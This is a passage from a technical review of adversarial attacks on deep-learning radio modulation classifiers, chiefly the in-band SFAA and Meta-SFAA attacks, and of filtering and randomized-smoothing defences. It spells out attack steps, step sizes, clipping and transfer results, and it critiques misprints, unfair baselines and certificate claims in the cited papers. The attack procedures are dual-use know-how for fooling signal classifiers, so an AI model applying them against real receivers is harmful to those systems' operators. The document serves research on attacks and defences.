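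They then replaced the power penalty with one that compares the Fourier transforms of the perturbation and the signal. Using the mean squared difference for this penalty barely improved the spectrum. The Huber loss, which limits the influence of very large differences, kept the perturbation in band much better, but Bob's error rate was much worse with the same weighting of the goals. Giving more weight to Bob's reception partly reduced his error rate but made the attack less effective against Eve. Moving a perturbation in band thus protects it from Eve's filter but also removes Bob's protection.

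These papers contradict Zhang and colleagues' 2024 claim that all existing attacks ignored the signal's spectrum. DelVecchio and colleagues had identified the problem four years earlier, including the risk from filters and spectrum checks. But they judged the spectral shape mainly by looking at plots, whereas OBER quantifies it.

### Keeping only the low frequencies

If out-of-band energy is mostly a by-product, an attacker should be able to remove it from a finished perturbation and still fool the classifier. Researchers tested a version of this idea in 2024 on RadioML2018.01A, a synthetic dataset with 24 modulations and 1,024 samples per signal. They applied the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which expresses a sequence as a sum of cosines, to the I and Q values separately. Each coefficient gives the strength of one cosine, with higher-numbered coefficients corresponding to faster cosines.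 Because I and Q were transformed separately, each coefficient combines frequencies above and below the carrier.

They first examined how sensitive the classifier is to each coefficient. Maiya and colleagues had done this for images by averaging the DCT of the gradient over a dataset. In four example radio signals, the largest gradients were mostly at low-frequency coefficients, for both I and Q. Perturbations from six attacks on one signal spread widely over the coefficients but were also strongest at low frequencies. One would expect this of a classifier that has learned from the signal itself, since the signal's energy is at low frequencies. The results are also evidence against applying to radio the idea that high frequencies are the easiest way to fool a network, though four signals are a small sample.

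The method starts from a perturbation that an ordinary attack has computed. It takes the perturbation's DCT, keeps the first $n$ coefficients for I and for Q, sets the rest to zero and transforms back. A binary search looks for the smallest $n$ for which the result still changes the classifier's prediction. It tests the middle of the possible range, then continues in the lower half if the attack still works and in the upper half if it doesn't. With 1,024 coefficients, this takes about ten tests.

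The experiment tested a plain convolutional network (CNN) and a residual network (ResNet), each on 24,000 correctly classified signals. Of the six attacks, BIM resembles PGD without its random starting point, MI-FGSM carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, and DeepFool moves towards the nearest boundary between classes. BS-FGM is Sadeghi and Larsson's smallest-step attack. The researchers measured distortion as the root-mean-square change to the signal, averaged over successful examples and ten strength settings.

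| Attack | Average fall in distortion, CNN / ResNet | Largest gain in success rate, CNN / ResNet (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.4% / 61.9% | 1.03 / 2.93 |
| BIM | 57.9% / 58.1% | 0.01 / 0.05 |
| PGD | 55.6% / 57.0% | 0.02 / 0.07 |
| MI-FGSM | 58.4% / 60.7% | 0.02 / 0.05 |
| DeepFool | 4.1% / 1.4% | 1.54 / 2.10 |
| BS-FGM | 8.0% / 10.7% | 0.10 / 0.17 |

A perturbation's energy scales with the square of its distortion, so reducing the distortion by 61% removes about 85% of the energy. The success rate never fell below that of the original attack.

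However, the figures for FGSM and PGD probably overstate how much the choice of frequencies reduces distortion. These attacks use all the strength they are allowed, even when less would succeed, so cutting coefficients until the attack barely works also removes the surplus. An attacker could also remove it by scaling down the whole perturbation. BS-FGM already does something close to that, and dropping coefficients then reduced its distortion by only 8–11%. The reduction from the choice of frequencies may therefore be closer to a tenth than a half.

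The binary search also assumes that an attack that works with a given number of coefficients will work with more. This assumption fails in one of the researchers' FGSM examples, where adding coefficients changed the classifier's prediction from right to wrong and then back to right. The search can then miss the smallest number that works. The example also shows how deleting part of a perturbation can raise the success rate, since the full perturbation sometimes overshoots.

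Image researchers had tried low-frequency attacks earlier. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) describes applying the DCT to the gradient at each step and dropping the high-frequency coefficients, which confines the search to low frequencies from the start. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) examined whether such attacks work well only because they search fewer values. Attacks confined to other frequency ranges generally did worse, so the low frequencies themselves mattered. Leading defences for ImageNet classifiers were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended networks, which suggests the defences had relied on perturbations being high-frequency.

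The 2024 radio method uses the classifier's outputs to set a separate cut-off for each signal. The cut-off can fall inside or outside the signal's band, so "low-frequency" here doesn't necessarily mean in-band. SFAA instead fixes the permitted frequencies before it computes anything.

### Is the focus band the signal's band?

Zhang and colleagues write that the focus bandwidth is generally the signal's bandwidth. But their formula applies it on each side of the carrier, so a setting of 1 MHz permits a range nearly 2 MHz wide. At an excess bandwidth of 0.35, the signal occupies ±0.675 MHz. Only 21 of the 128 frequency values fall within the signal's range, but 31 are in-band under OBER.

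If a perturbation spread its energy evenly over the 31 values, the other ten would hold 32% of it, all beyond ±0.675 MHz, yet OBER would register no leakage. The clean signal has only noise there, and it is weak even near the edge of its own band. With an ideal root-raised-cosine filter, the type O'Shea and colleagues used, only about 6% of the signal's energy lies beyond ±0.5 MHz. A filter matched closely to the signal would therefore remove a substantial part of such a perturbation.

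Some allowance is reasonable because real filters have sloping edges and Eve's estimate of the carrier frequency is never exact. The right amount is harder to determine because the excess bandwidth of 0.35 comes from O'Shea and colleagues' description of an earlier version of the dataset, and Zhang and colleagues list no value for their own simulated signals. A larger excess bandwidth would widen the signal and reduce the mismatch, and at the maximum of 1 the signal would occupy the full ±1 MHz.

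A single focus band also has to work for every modulation. O'Shea and West applied the root-raised-cosine filter to the phase-shift, QAM and PAM signals, and used GNU Radio's standard blocks for the frequency-shift and analogue signals. They aimed for similar symbol rates and occupied bandwidths, but analogue signals have no symbol rate from which to calculate the band.

Even a wide band can't contain all of a short perturbation's energy. The discrete Fourier transform samples the spectrum at only 128 frequencies, and a perturbation that is zero at all 97 out-of-band frequencies still has some energy between them, because it starts and stops abruptly. Engineers usually reserve the term "spectral leakage" for this effect of cutting a sequence short, while Zhang and colleagues use "frequency leakage" for any perturbation energy outside the signal's band. If the 31 in-band values are independent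 and equally strong on average, roughly 1% of the energy of an isolated 128-sample perturbation lies beyond ±1 MHz, even though its OBER is zero.

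## Optimising a perturbation in the frequency domain

In the spectrum-focused frequency adversarial attack (SFAA) of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker chooses values for the perturbation's in-band frequencies and derives the waveform from them, whereas with FGSM and PGD the attacker chooses a value for every sample and does not directly control the spectrum. For a recording of 128 samples, an SFAA attacker adjusts 31 complex numbers, or 62 real ones, instead of 256 I and Q values.

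Zhang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that all existing attacks worked in the time domain, but one attack in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2021) computes the gradient with respect to a frequency-domain input and scales the result to a power budget. That attack targets a classifier that takes frequency values as input and may change any of them, whereas SFAA targets a classifier that takes I/Q samples and changes only the in-band frequencies.

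### The steps of the attack

The attacker starts with a list $s$ of 128 frequency values. At eight samples per symbol, the first 16 and the last 15 positions are in-band. The attacker fills these with random numbers, sets the other 97 to zero, and converts the list into a waveform with the inverse Fourier transform:

$$\delta[n] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} s[k]\, e^{j2\pi kn/N}.$$

Some values of this waveform may exceed the strength limit, which was 0.1 in the experiments. The attacker clips them, so that anything above 0.1 becomes 0.1 and anything below −0.1 becomes −0.1. The next step is to add the clipped perturbation to the signal, run the classifier, and read off $q$, its confidence in the true modulation. A loss function turns the confidence into a number to optimise:

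$$L = -\log_{10}\left(1 - q + 10^{-6}\right).$$

The small constant keeps the formula from taking the logarithm of zero when the classifier is completely certain.

The attacker then needs to know how the loss depends on each frequency value. Backpropagation, the chain-rule calculation that also drives training, works backwards from the loss through the network, the clipping and the inverse transform. Let $g[n]$ be the gradient for sample $n$ of the perturbation, with its I part as the real part and its Q part as the imaginary part. The gradient for frequency $k$ is then

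$$G[k] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} g[n]\, e^{-j2\pi kn/N},$$

which is the Fourier transform of the sample gradient, divided by $N$. I and Q values that clipping holds at the limit contribute nothing to this sum, because a small change in the frequency values leaves them where they are.

Finally, the attacker moves each in-band value by a fixed step of 0.02 in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process from the inverse transform. Zhang and colleagues chose 100 rounds.

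Like FGSM and PGD, SFAA uses only the sign of the gradient. Taking the sign pushes energy out of band in those attacks, but SFAA applies it to each frequency value separately, so it cannot move energy from one frequency to another. It only makes the step equally large at every in-band frequency, regardless of how much that frequency matters to the classifier. DC-PGD, the attack in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, filters the sample gradient and then takes its sign, which can spread energy out of band again.

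The printed update formula doesn't specify that the 97 out-of-band values stay at zero, but they must have stayed there in the experiments, because a sign step on all 128 values would change every frequency by the same amount and put about three quarters of the added energy out of band.

### Why clipping puts some energy back

Before clipping, all 97 out-of-band values are zero. Clipping flattens the waveform's peaks and leaves corners, which require high frequencies. For example, clipping a 0.5 MHz sine wave of amplitude 0.15 at 0.1 leaves about 98% of the remaining energy at 0.5 MHz and moves about 2% to 1.5 MHz and higher odd multiples, outside the focus band. Replacing each sample of the same wave with its sign would move 18%.

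Radio engineers know this effect from ordinary transmitters. Orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM) sends data on many neighbouring frequencies at once, and a transmitter builds its waveform much as SFAA does, from a list of frequency values padded with zeros. The waveform has high peaks, which amplifiers distort, so engineers often clip it first. Bielefeld, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *On Signal Peak Power Constraint of Over-the-Air Federated Learning*, write the spectrum after clipping as

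$$X[k] = G[k] + D[k],$$

where $G$ is the original spectrum and $D$ is the Fourier transform of what clipping changed. At the padded frequencies $G$ is zero but $D$ generally isn't.

The classic remedy is to clip, set the out-of-band values back to zero, and repeat both steps, because removing the out-of-band energy can make the peaks grow again. *Filtered Multi-Tone Spread Spectrum with Overlapping Subbands* (2025) describes another, in which the transmitter cancels each peak with a pulse that lies within the transmission band. SFAA uses neither method, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that clipping may add high-frequency components but say these are usually very small.

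SFAA's perturbations had an average OBER of −17.62 dB over 100 signals, so about 1.7% of their energy was out of band. In the same test, the share for FGSM, PGD and UAP was at least 22%, more than twelve times as much.

Frequent clipping can produce only a small leak. If the unclipped waveform resembles Gaussian noise with its energy spread evenly over the band, a leak of 1.7% corresponds to clipping at 1.35 times the root-mean-square value, which clips about 18% of the I and Q values. The attacker could avoid the leak by scaling down the whole waveform until its largest value fitted under the limit, but a single peak would then limit the strength of the rest of the perturbation.

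### Two apparent misprints

A reader who implemented SFAA exactly as printed would get an attack that doesn't work. The published update is

$$s_{m+1} = s_m + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{s_m} L\big),$$

and the plus sign makes the loss rise. When the classifier's confidence in the true class is $q = 0.9$, the loss is $-\log_{10} 0.1 = 1$. When the confidence has fallen to $q = 0.1$, the loss is $-\log_{10} 0.9 \approx 0.046$. Raising the loss would therefore make the classifier more confident of the right answer, so the update needs a minus sign.

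Zhang and colleagues evidently intended this. They say that the loss should penalise confidence in the correct label, and when they reuse it to train the generator for CrCu-SFAA, they say the goal is to reduce $q$. The large falls in accuracy in their experiments also imply that their code lowered the loss. The plus sign nevertheless appears in the preprint and in the journal paper's formulas for SFAA and Meta-SFAA.

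The printed formula may come from the usual way of writing gradient attacks. *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the model for Meta-SFAA, uses the loss $-\log q$ and increases it with a plus sign in the update. That is correct because the loss grows as $q$ falls. With base-10 logarithms, it is 0.046 at $q = 0.9$ and 1 at $q = 0.1$. Changing the loss to $-\log(1-q)$ but keeping the old update would produce the printed formula.

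Once the sign is corrected, SFAA would take the same steps with its unusual loss as with the standard one, apart from the effects of rounding errors and the small constant. Lowering $-\log(1-q)$ and raising $-\log q$ both lower $q$, so the two gradients differ only by a scale factor, which the sign operation discards. Any advantage over PGD must therefore come from something other than the loss.

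The other apparent misprint concerns clipping. The journal paper defines the function as

$$\mathrm{Clip}(a) = \begin{cases} a, & a > 0 \\ 0, & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

which deletes every negative value and lets positive values grow without limit. Yet Zhang and colleagues introduce it as a way to keep the L∞ norm within range, and they describe SFAA's perturbation values as widely distributed within the limit. A function that does what they describe is

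$$\mathrm{Clip}(a) = \min\big(\epsilon, \max(-\epsilon, a)\big),$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$, applied to I and Q separately. The amplitude clipper that Bielefeld and colleagues use is slightly different. It treats I and Q as one complex value and shortens it to the limit without changing its phase.

The measured OBER also suggests that the experiments didn't use the printed function. If the waveform again resembles Gaussian noise, setting its negative values to zero would turn about a third of the remaining energy into a constant offset, which would appear as a spike at the carrier frequency. About 5% of the energy would fall out of band, roughly three times the share Zhang and colleagues measured.

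### Results against a known classifier

Zhang and colleagues tested SFAA on DeepModNet, a classifier they built. Without an attack, it performed about as well on RML2016.10a as four standard image-recognition networks. All the attacks had a strength limit of 0.1, and the iterative ones had a step size of 0.02.

| Attack | Steps | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SFAA | 40 | 36.19% |
| SFAA | 60 | 24.36% |
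| SFAA | 80 | 18.70% |
| SFAA | 100 | 15.86% |
| SFAA | 120 | 14.19% |
| PGD | 10 | 20.40% |
| PGD | 15 | 18.65% |
| PGD | 20 | 18.15% |
| PGD | 30 | 17.74% |

For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used 100 steps for SFAA and 10 for PGD, and concluded that SFAA was the strongest attack. Its lead over PGD was 4.5 percentage points, but this shrinks to 1.9 points when PGD runs for 30 steps. Accuracy under PGD was levelling off by then, so a longer run might not have closed the gap, but the table has no PGD result beyond 30 steps.

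Every step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so SFAA needed ten times as much computation as PGD in the main comparison. With similar amounts of computation, PGD was much more effective, reducing the classifier's accuracy to 17.74% after 30 steps, compared with 36.19% for SFAA after 40.

However, the two attacks apply the step of 0.02 to different quantities. PGD changes every I and Q value by 0.02, whereas SFAA changes frequency values by 0.02, and the inverse transform then divides by 128. If SFAA treats the real and imaginary parts of each frequency value separately, as FGSM treats I and Q, one step changes the I and Q values by only about 0.0009 in root-mean-square terms, or 1/23 of a PGD step, even when all 31 in-band values change. PGD can reach the limit in five steps, while SFAA can reach a root-mean-square value of at most 0.035 after 40 steps and 0.087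 after 100, ignoring clipping and the random starting values.

Much of the improvement between 40 and 100 steps may therefore have come from the perturbation getting stronger. A larger step size would probably have let SFAA reach the same strength with less computation. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues used 50 steps of 0.05, which can move a frequency value slightly further than 100 steps of 0.02. The table shows that this setting of SFAA was slow, but not that searching in the frequency domain is slow in general.

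Although the four attacks had the same strength limit, their perturbations differed in energy. SFAA's had the least, about half as much as FGSM's, so the comparison favoured the other attacks in this respect.

The averages cover all 20 noise levels, so they also don't show where SFAA gained its lead. Zhang and colleagues report that SFAA fooled the classifier completely at low SNR but performed about as well as PGD above 10 dB. At the noisiest levels, the classifier does little better than chance (about 9%) even without an attack. Turning its lucky guesses into errors lowers the average but gives Alice hardly any extra protection. For example, an attack that reduced accuracy from 10% to zero at eight of the 20 noise levels would lower the average by four points, close to SFAA's lead over ten-step PGD.

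An attacker who knows the network can push nearly every example into a wrong class, so accuracy can fall below chance. The 15.86% accuracy under SFAA may therefore be well above the lowest an attack could reach. In a later test, SFAA reduced the accuracy of three other networks to below 7%.

The stronger result is that SFAA matched PGD on clean signals with a quarter as many adjustable numbers, while putting less than a twelfth as large a share of its energy out of band. Against a known classifier without a filter, SFAA could evidently make up in band for any advantage PGD gained from its out-of-band energy.

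### Transfer to unseen classifiers

Alice rarely knows Eve's network, so she has to compute the perturbation on a substitute. Zhang and colleagues computed SFAA perturbations on each of five networks and tested them on all five, again using all 11 modulations and all noise levels of RML2016.10a. Each row below is an attacked network, and each column is the substitute used to compute the perturbation.

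| Target | From DeepModNet | From VGG-11 | From GoogLeNet | From ResNet-18 | From ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepModNet | 13.98% | 37.41% | 32.10% | 37.10% | 32.38% |
| VGG-11 | 39.14% | 10.08% | 38.01% | 35.39% | 32.46% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.46% | 40.60% | 6.42% | 38.17% | 35.07% |
| ResNet-18 | 34.56% | 32.14% | 32.66% | 5.13% | 26.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 39.78% | 38.26% | 38.08% | 35.44% | 6.54% |

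When the substitute and the target were the same network, accuracy fell to between 5.13% and 13.98%, averaging 8.4%. The perturbation lost much of its effect on other networks, where accuracy was between 26.20% and 40.60%, averaging 35.7%. The table omits accuracy without an attack, so it doesn't show how much of the effect remained.

DeepModNet's 13.98% also differs from the 15.86% that Zhang and colleagues reported for 100 steps in the earlier test. The figure is closer to their result for 120 steps, and they don't explain the difference.

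Success depended on the pairing of substitute and target network. Perturbations from ResNet-50 reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 26.20%, but those from ResNet-18 left ResNet-50 at 35.44%. ResNet-50 was the best substitute, reducing the other four networks to an average accuracy of 31.5%, and DeepModNet was the worst, at 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues' description of DeepModNet as the hardest network to attack holds when the attacker knows the network, but perturbations from other networks worked better on it, on average, than on VGG-11, GoogLeNet or ResNet-50.

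*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found the same dependence in a much larger study, which covered 3,540 ordered pairs of substitute and target among 60 detectors of faked images. It concludes that transfer depends on the combination of substitute, attack and target. A low success rate from one substitute can hide a weakness that another would expose, and so can an average over many pairs. Eve can't know which substitute Alice will use, so the lowest accuracy in each row of the SFAA table is more relevant to her than the average.

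FGSM, PGD and UAP also became less effective on an unseen network, but SFAA's effectiveness fell the most. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Over 100 steps, the attacker fits the perturbation to fine details of the substitute's decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes. Another network's boundaries are in slightly different places, so these fine adjustments are useless there. FGSM takes one rough step and has less opportunity to overfit. UAP's effectiveness fell the least, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the fact that its perturbation has to work on a whole dataset and so can't depend as heavily on details.

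The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. A direct test would measure accuracy on both the substitute and an unseen network as the number of steps grows. If SFAA overfits, accuracy on the unseen network should stop falling, or even rise, while accuracy on the substitute continues to fall. Zhang and colleagues say that they stopped at 100 steps partly to avoid serious overfitting, but they list accuracies for different step counts only for the network that SFAA was optimised on.

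Other differences could have contributed. SFAA's perturbations had about half the energy of FGSM's, and a weaker perturbation is less likely to cause an error when its direction isn't quite right for the new network. SFAA also started from the lowest accuracy, so accuracy had the most room to recover. Limiting the perturbation to the signal's band might help or hinder transfer, but testing that would require SFAA and PGD perturbations with equal energy and similarly thorough optimisation.

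Some attacks on radio classifiers do transfer well. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) reports good transfer for PGD and for FGM, a relative of FGSM. Both attacks were computed on two substitute networks, using 1,000 test signals, and applied to a third network. But all three networks were transformers with different settings, so they may have been more alike than, say, VGG-11 and ResNet-50.

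### Meta-SFAA

To improve transfer, Zhang and colleagues optimised SFAA on 12 substitutes instead of one. They trained four kinds of network (DeepModNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-11) with three training algorithms each. The target, GoogLeNet, was not among the substitutes.

The attack, Meta-SFAA, consists of 15 tasks. For each task, the attacker picks four substitute networks at random and uses three of them for 50 training steps. Each training step averages the three networks' logits (the raw scores a network converts into confidences), calculates one confidence from the average, and updates the in-band frequency values as SFAA does. After the 50 steps, the attacker takes one test step on the fourth network. The next task starts from the resulting perturbation with a new random choice of networks.

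The test step is meant to imitate an attack on an unseen classifier. The idea comes from Yuan and colleagues, who used it on image classifiers. They wanted a perturbation that would still work on the test network after a training step on the others. Writing $J_{\text{train}}$ and $J_{\text{test}}$ for the two losses and $\alpha$ for the size of the training step, they used the approximation

$$J_{\text{test}}\big(x + \alpha \nabla J_{\text{train}}(x)\big) \approx J_{\text{test}}(x) + \alpha\, \nabla J_{\text{train}}(x) \cdot \nabla J_{\text{test}}(x).$$

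The last term is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. Maximising the whole expression therefore favours changes that fool both the training networks and the test network, and these changes are more likely to fool other networks.

Meta-SFAA differs from Yuan and colleagues' method in what it carries forward from each task, and this may matter. Yuan and colleagues compute the test step from the point that the training steps reach, then return to the start of the task and add only the change from the test step. Meta-SFAA, as described, carries the whole perturbation forward, including the changes from the 50 training steps. Of every 51 steps it keeps, 50 follow the average of three networks. It is therefore close to an ordinary ensemble attack (one that optimises a perturbation on several networks at once) with an occasional step on a different network.

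Results from images suggest that most of the attack's success would come from the ensemble. Yuan and colleagues compared their full method with a plain ensemble on six unseen ImageNet classifiers. The plain ensemble fooled five of them 96.3–97.5% of the time, and the full method raised this to 99.0–99.5%. On the sixth, a defended network, success rose from 67.8% to 71.4%. When they left out the training steps and used one random network at a time, success fell to 81.5–89.4% on the first five and 52.5% on the sixth.

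Meta-SFAA's imitation of an unseen classifier is also fairly weak. The collection contains three networks of each kind, so with random selection, the test network is the same kind as at least one of the three training networks in about half of the tasks. GoogLeNet, by contrast, differs in design from all the substitutes.

Zhang and colleagues plot accuracy against noise level and give no average. They report that Meta-SFAA was much more effective than SFAA on the unseen network, GoogLeNet, and surpassed PGD. GoogLeNet was a demanding target because it resisted perturbations from other networks best in the cross-model table, with an average accuracy of 38.3%. But it was the only target, and success depends so much on the pair of networks that the ranking might differ for others. The plot's caption names DeepModNet as the target, but the text is more likely to be right, since DeepModNet is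 one of the substitutes and attacking it wouldn't test transfer to an unseen design.

A fairer comparison would also give PGD the same 12 substitutes. Meta-SFAA used far more information about how modulation classifiers behave than an attack computed on a single network, and Zhang and colleagues report no ensemble version of PGD. Their result shows that an in-band attack can transfer better than ordinary PGD. They attribute the gain to meta-learning, which alternates training and test steps, but it could have come mostly from using more networks.

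Meta-SFAA requires a lot of computation. With 15 tasks of 50 training steps and one test step each, it needs 765 forward and backward passes per batch of signals, compared with 100 for SFAA and 10 for PGD. Each training pass involves three networks, so the attacker runs a network forwards and backwards 2,265 times per batch.

The paper is inconsistent about these settings. The description of the experiment and the table of computing costs both give 15 tasks and 50 training steps, but the text accompanying the table gives 10 tasks and 15 steps. The second pair of settings would need only 160 passes, about a fifth as many as the first. Both pairs are also far from the 40 tasks with five training steps each that Yuan and colleagues recommended.

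The number of steps could affect how well the perturbation stays in band, as well as how much computation the attack needs. Clipping changes the waveform but not the frequency values used to generate it, so those values can keep growing. After 765 steps of 0.02 in the same direction, they would be more than seven times as large as after SFAA's 100 steps. Clipping would then flatten most of the waveform into something like a square wave, and up to about 20% of its energy could end up out of band. Real gradients change direction during an attack, so the out-of-band share would probably be smaller. Zhang and colleagues measured OBER for SFAA but not for Meta-SFAA, the version that transfers best, so it remains unclear whether Meta-SFAA is as well confined.

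## Defences that rely on filtering or frequency features

SFAA keeps its perturbation within the signal's band, which helps the attacker only if the receiver filters or inspects other frequencies. Spectral defences do this on the assumption that the signal and the perturbation occupy different frequencies. If that holds, the receiver can discard the frequencies the signal doesn't use and lose little of the signal.

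In *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that designed SFAA, combined a low-pass filter with a majority vote over noisy copies of the recording. They report that this defence, filtered randomized smoothing (FRS), raises accuracy under attack in experiments, and they also claim a mathematical guarantee for it. The accuracy gain and the guarantee depend on the spectrum in different ways.

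### What the filter removes

FRS uses a second-order Butterworth filter, a standard design that passes low frequencies evenly and weakens higher ones gradually. If its gain at zero frequency is 1, the share of energy it passes at frequency number $k$ is

$$|H(k)|^2 = \frac{1}{1 + (k/k_c)^4},$$

where $k_c$ is the cut-off. The filter passes half the energy at the cut-off and a seventeenth at twice the cut-off. A higher-order filter has a sharper edge but shifts the waveform more in time.

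Zhang, Zhong and colleagues measured how much energy the signal and the perturbation each keep on RML2016.10a with a cut-off of 5. With an excess bandwidth of 0.35, the signal's band extends to about number 11, so this cut-off is well inside it. The last column below shows the change in the signal-to-perturbation ratio, which is the difference between the other two columns.

| Modulation | Signal energy kept (dB) | Perturbation energy kept (dB) | Change in ratio (dB) |
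|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | −1.75 | −3.83 | +2.08 |
| CPFSK | −1.01 | −2.93 | +1.92 |
| GFSK | −0.29 | −2.13 | +1.84 |
| QPSK | −1.59 | −3.37 | +1.78 |
| Wideband FM | −0.21 | −1.32 | +1.11 |
| AM-DSB | −0.20 | −1.28 | +1.08 |
| 8PSK | −1.62 | −2.59 | +0.97 |
| 16QAM | −1.62 | −2.52 | +0.90 |
| 64QAM | −1.63 | −2.51 | +0.88 |
| PAM4 | −1.65 | −1.77 | +0.12 |
| AM-SSB | −9.79 | −2.99 | −6.80 |
| Average | −1.94 | −2.47 | +0.53 |

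On average, the filter kept 64% of the signal's energy and 57% of the perturbation's, so it improved the signal-to-perturbation ratio by only 0.5 dB. Without AM-SSB, the improvement would be 1.3 dB.

Judging by these figures, attack energy seems less widely spread than Zhang, Zhong and colleagues describe. By the formula above, white noise would keep only 9% of its energy, so a perturbation that keeps 57% must have more than half of its energy inside the signal's band. FGSM and PGD do leak energy outside that band, as the OBER measurements showed, but a filter can't remove most of what they add without removing the signal too.

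AM-SSB is the exception because the filter removes about 90% of the signal. Maroto and colleagues observed that the AM-SSB examples contain only noise, which could explain the loss. White noise would lose 10.6 dB in this filter, close to the 9.79 dB measured. This explanation is simpler than the one from Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, who suggest that their symmetric filter may damage a signal that occupies only one side of the carrier. A symmetric filter treats the two sides alike, and AM-DSB, which occupies both, lost almost nothing.

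### Accuracy with the filter

For the accuracy tests, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues attacked the VT-CNN2 classifier with FGSM and PGD. When they applied the filter only during testing, accuracy rose with the cut-off at first, because the classifier received more of the signal, and then fell as more of the perturbation got through. When they also trained the classifier on filtered signals, accuracy was higher and levelled off at a cut-off of 20, which they chose for the filter.

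FRS, which combines filtering with random noise, raised accuracy by an average of 19.37 percentage points under FGSM and 18.21 under PGD. Training on attacked examples and training on examples with added Gaussian noise both worked against weak attacks but lost their effect against stronger ones, where FRS still helped.

These gains are hard to attribute to the removal of out-of-band energy. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues themselves found in their measurements that the filter removes similar shares of signal and perturbation once the cut-off exceeds 15, which is why they had recommended a small cut-off. At a cut-off of 20, the signal-to-perturbation ratio should be almost the same as without a filter.

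The filter could have helped in other ways. With a cut-off of 20, it removes about two thirds of white noise, which makes a noisy recording easier to classify whether or not anyone has attacked it. Training on filtered signals also produces a different network, so if the attacker computed the perturbation on the original network, it would be less effective against the new one.

The gains therefore depend heavily on how the attacker computed the perturbations, and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues never say that the attack gradients passed through the filter. An attacker could easily include the filter, because it is a linear operation and backpropagation can run through it as through any layer of the network. The resulting gradient is weaker at the frequencies the filter blocks, so the attacker stops wasting energy out of band. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues criticise adversarial training because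 it fails against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, but their own accuracy tests may not have included such an attack.

### What the certificate covers

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a recording, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. For a base classifier $f$, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

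A small perturbation shifts all the noisy copies slightly. If their spread is large compared with the shift, the classifier still gives most of them the same label, and this guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result.

FRS can apply the filter on either side of the noise. In post-smoothing filtering, the receiver adds the noise and then filters each copy. Let $\underline{p_A}$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common class and $\overline{p_B}$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. The certified radius, the L2 norm below which no perturbation can change the answer, is

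$$R_{\text{post}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B})\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of $1.28\sigma$.

In pre-smoothing filtering, the receiver filters the recording once and then adds noise to the copies. The radius becomes

$$R_{\text{pre}} = \frac{R_{\text{rs}}}{L},$$

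where $R_{\text{rs}}$ is the radius of the smoothed classifier that follows the filter, and $L$ is the filter's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. For a linear filter, this factor is at most the peak gain. With a gain of 1 at zero frequency, a Butterworth filter therefore leaves the radius unchanged. Reducing the gain to one half would double the radius on paper, but it would also halve the signal's amplitude relative to the noise, so fewer copies would receive the right answer.

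Neither formula assumes anything about the perturbation's frequencies, so the certificate covers every perturbation with a norm below the radius, including those from SFAA and future attacks. Computing the perturbation through the filter or keeping it in band does not help an attacker who stays below that radius. The improvement in accuracy has no such guarantee, and to the extent that it comes from removing the perturbation, it depends on the attacker leaking energy out of band.

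Filtering can still strengthen the certificate. When the receiver filters after adding noise, it removes most of the noise but little of the signal, so the classifier labels more noisy copies correctly and $\underline{p_A}$ rises. This happens even if the attacker puts no energy out of band. When the receiver filters first, only the filtered perturbation has to stay below $R_{\text{rs}}$. With a cut-off of 20, a perturbation at frequency number 40 could then have a norm of about four times $R_{\text{rs}}$ and still be certified. The certified norm increases little or not at all for in-band perturbations, so the guarantee is weakest against in-band attacks.

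### How large the certified radius is

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if the classifier gives all 10,000 copies the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is only $0.001^{1/10000} \approx 0.9993$, which limits the radius to $3.2\sigma$.

They set $\sigma = 0.001$ and call it the noise variance, but in their formulas $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If 0.001 is the standard deviation, the radius can't exceed 0.0032. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.032 and the radius can reach 0.10.

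The paper doesn't give the signal's norm, which would help decide between the two readings, but it can be estimated from the filter measurements. They imply an average signal-to-perturbation ratio of about 15.1 dB before filtering. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues give L2 budgets of 0.015 and 0.03 for their spectral tests, but don't specify which one these measurements used. The signal's norm would be about 0.085 with the smaller budget or 0.17 with the larger.

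| Reading of 0.001 | Noise power relative to signal | Largest possible radius | Radius relative to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | −15 to −21 dB | 0.0032 | −28 to −35 dB |
| Variance | +9 to +15 dB | 0.10 | −5 to +1 dB |

If 0.001 were the variance, the noise would have about 9 to 35 times the signal's power, and the classifier could hardly work, so 0.001 is more plausibly the standard deviation. That reading also fits the budgets of 0.001 and 0.003 that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used for adversarial training in the same comparison. However, they mention 0.01 and 0.02 as example radii, which would be unattainable with a standard deviation of 0.001.

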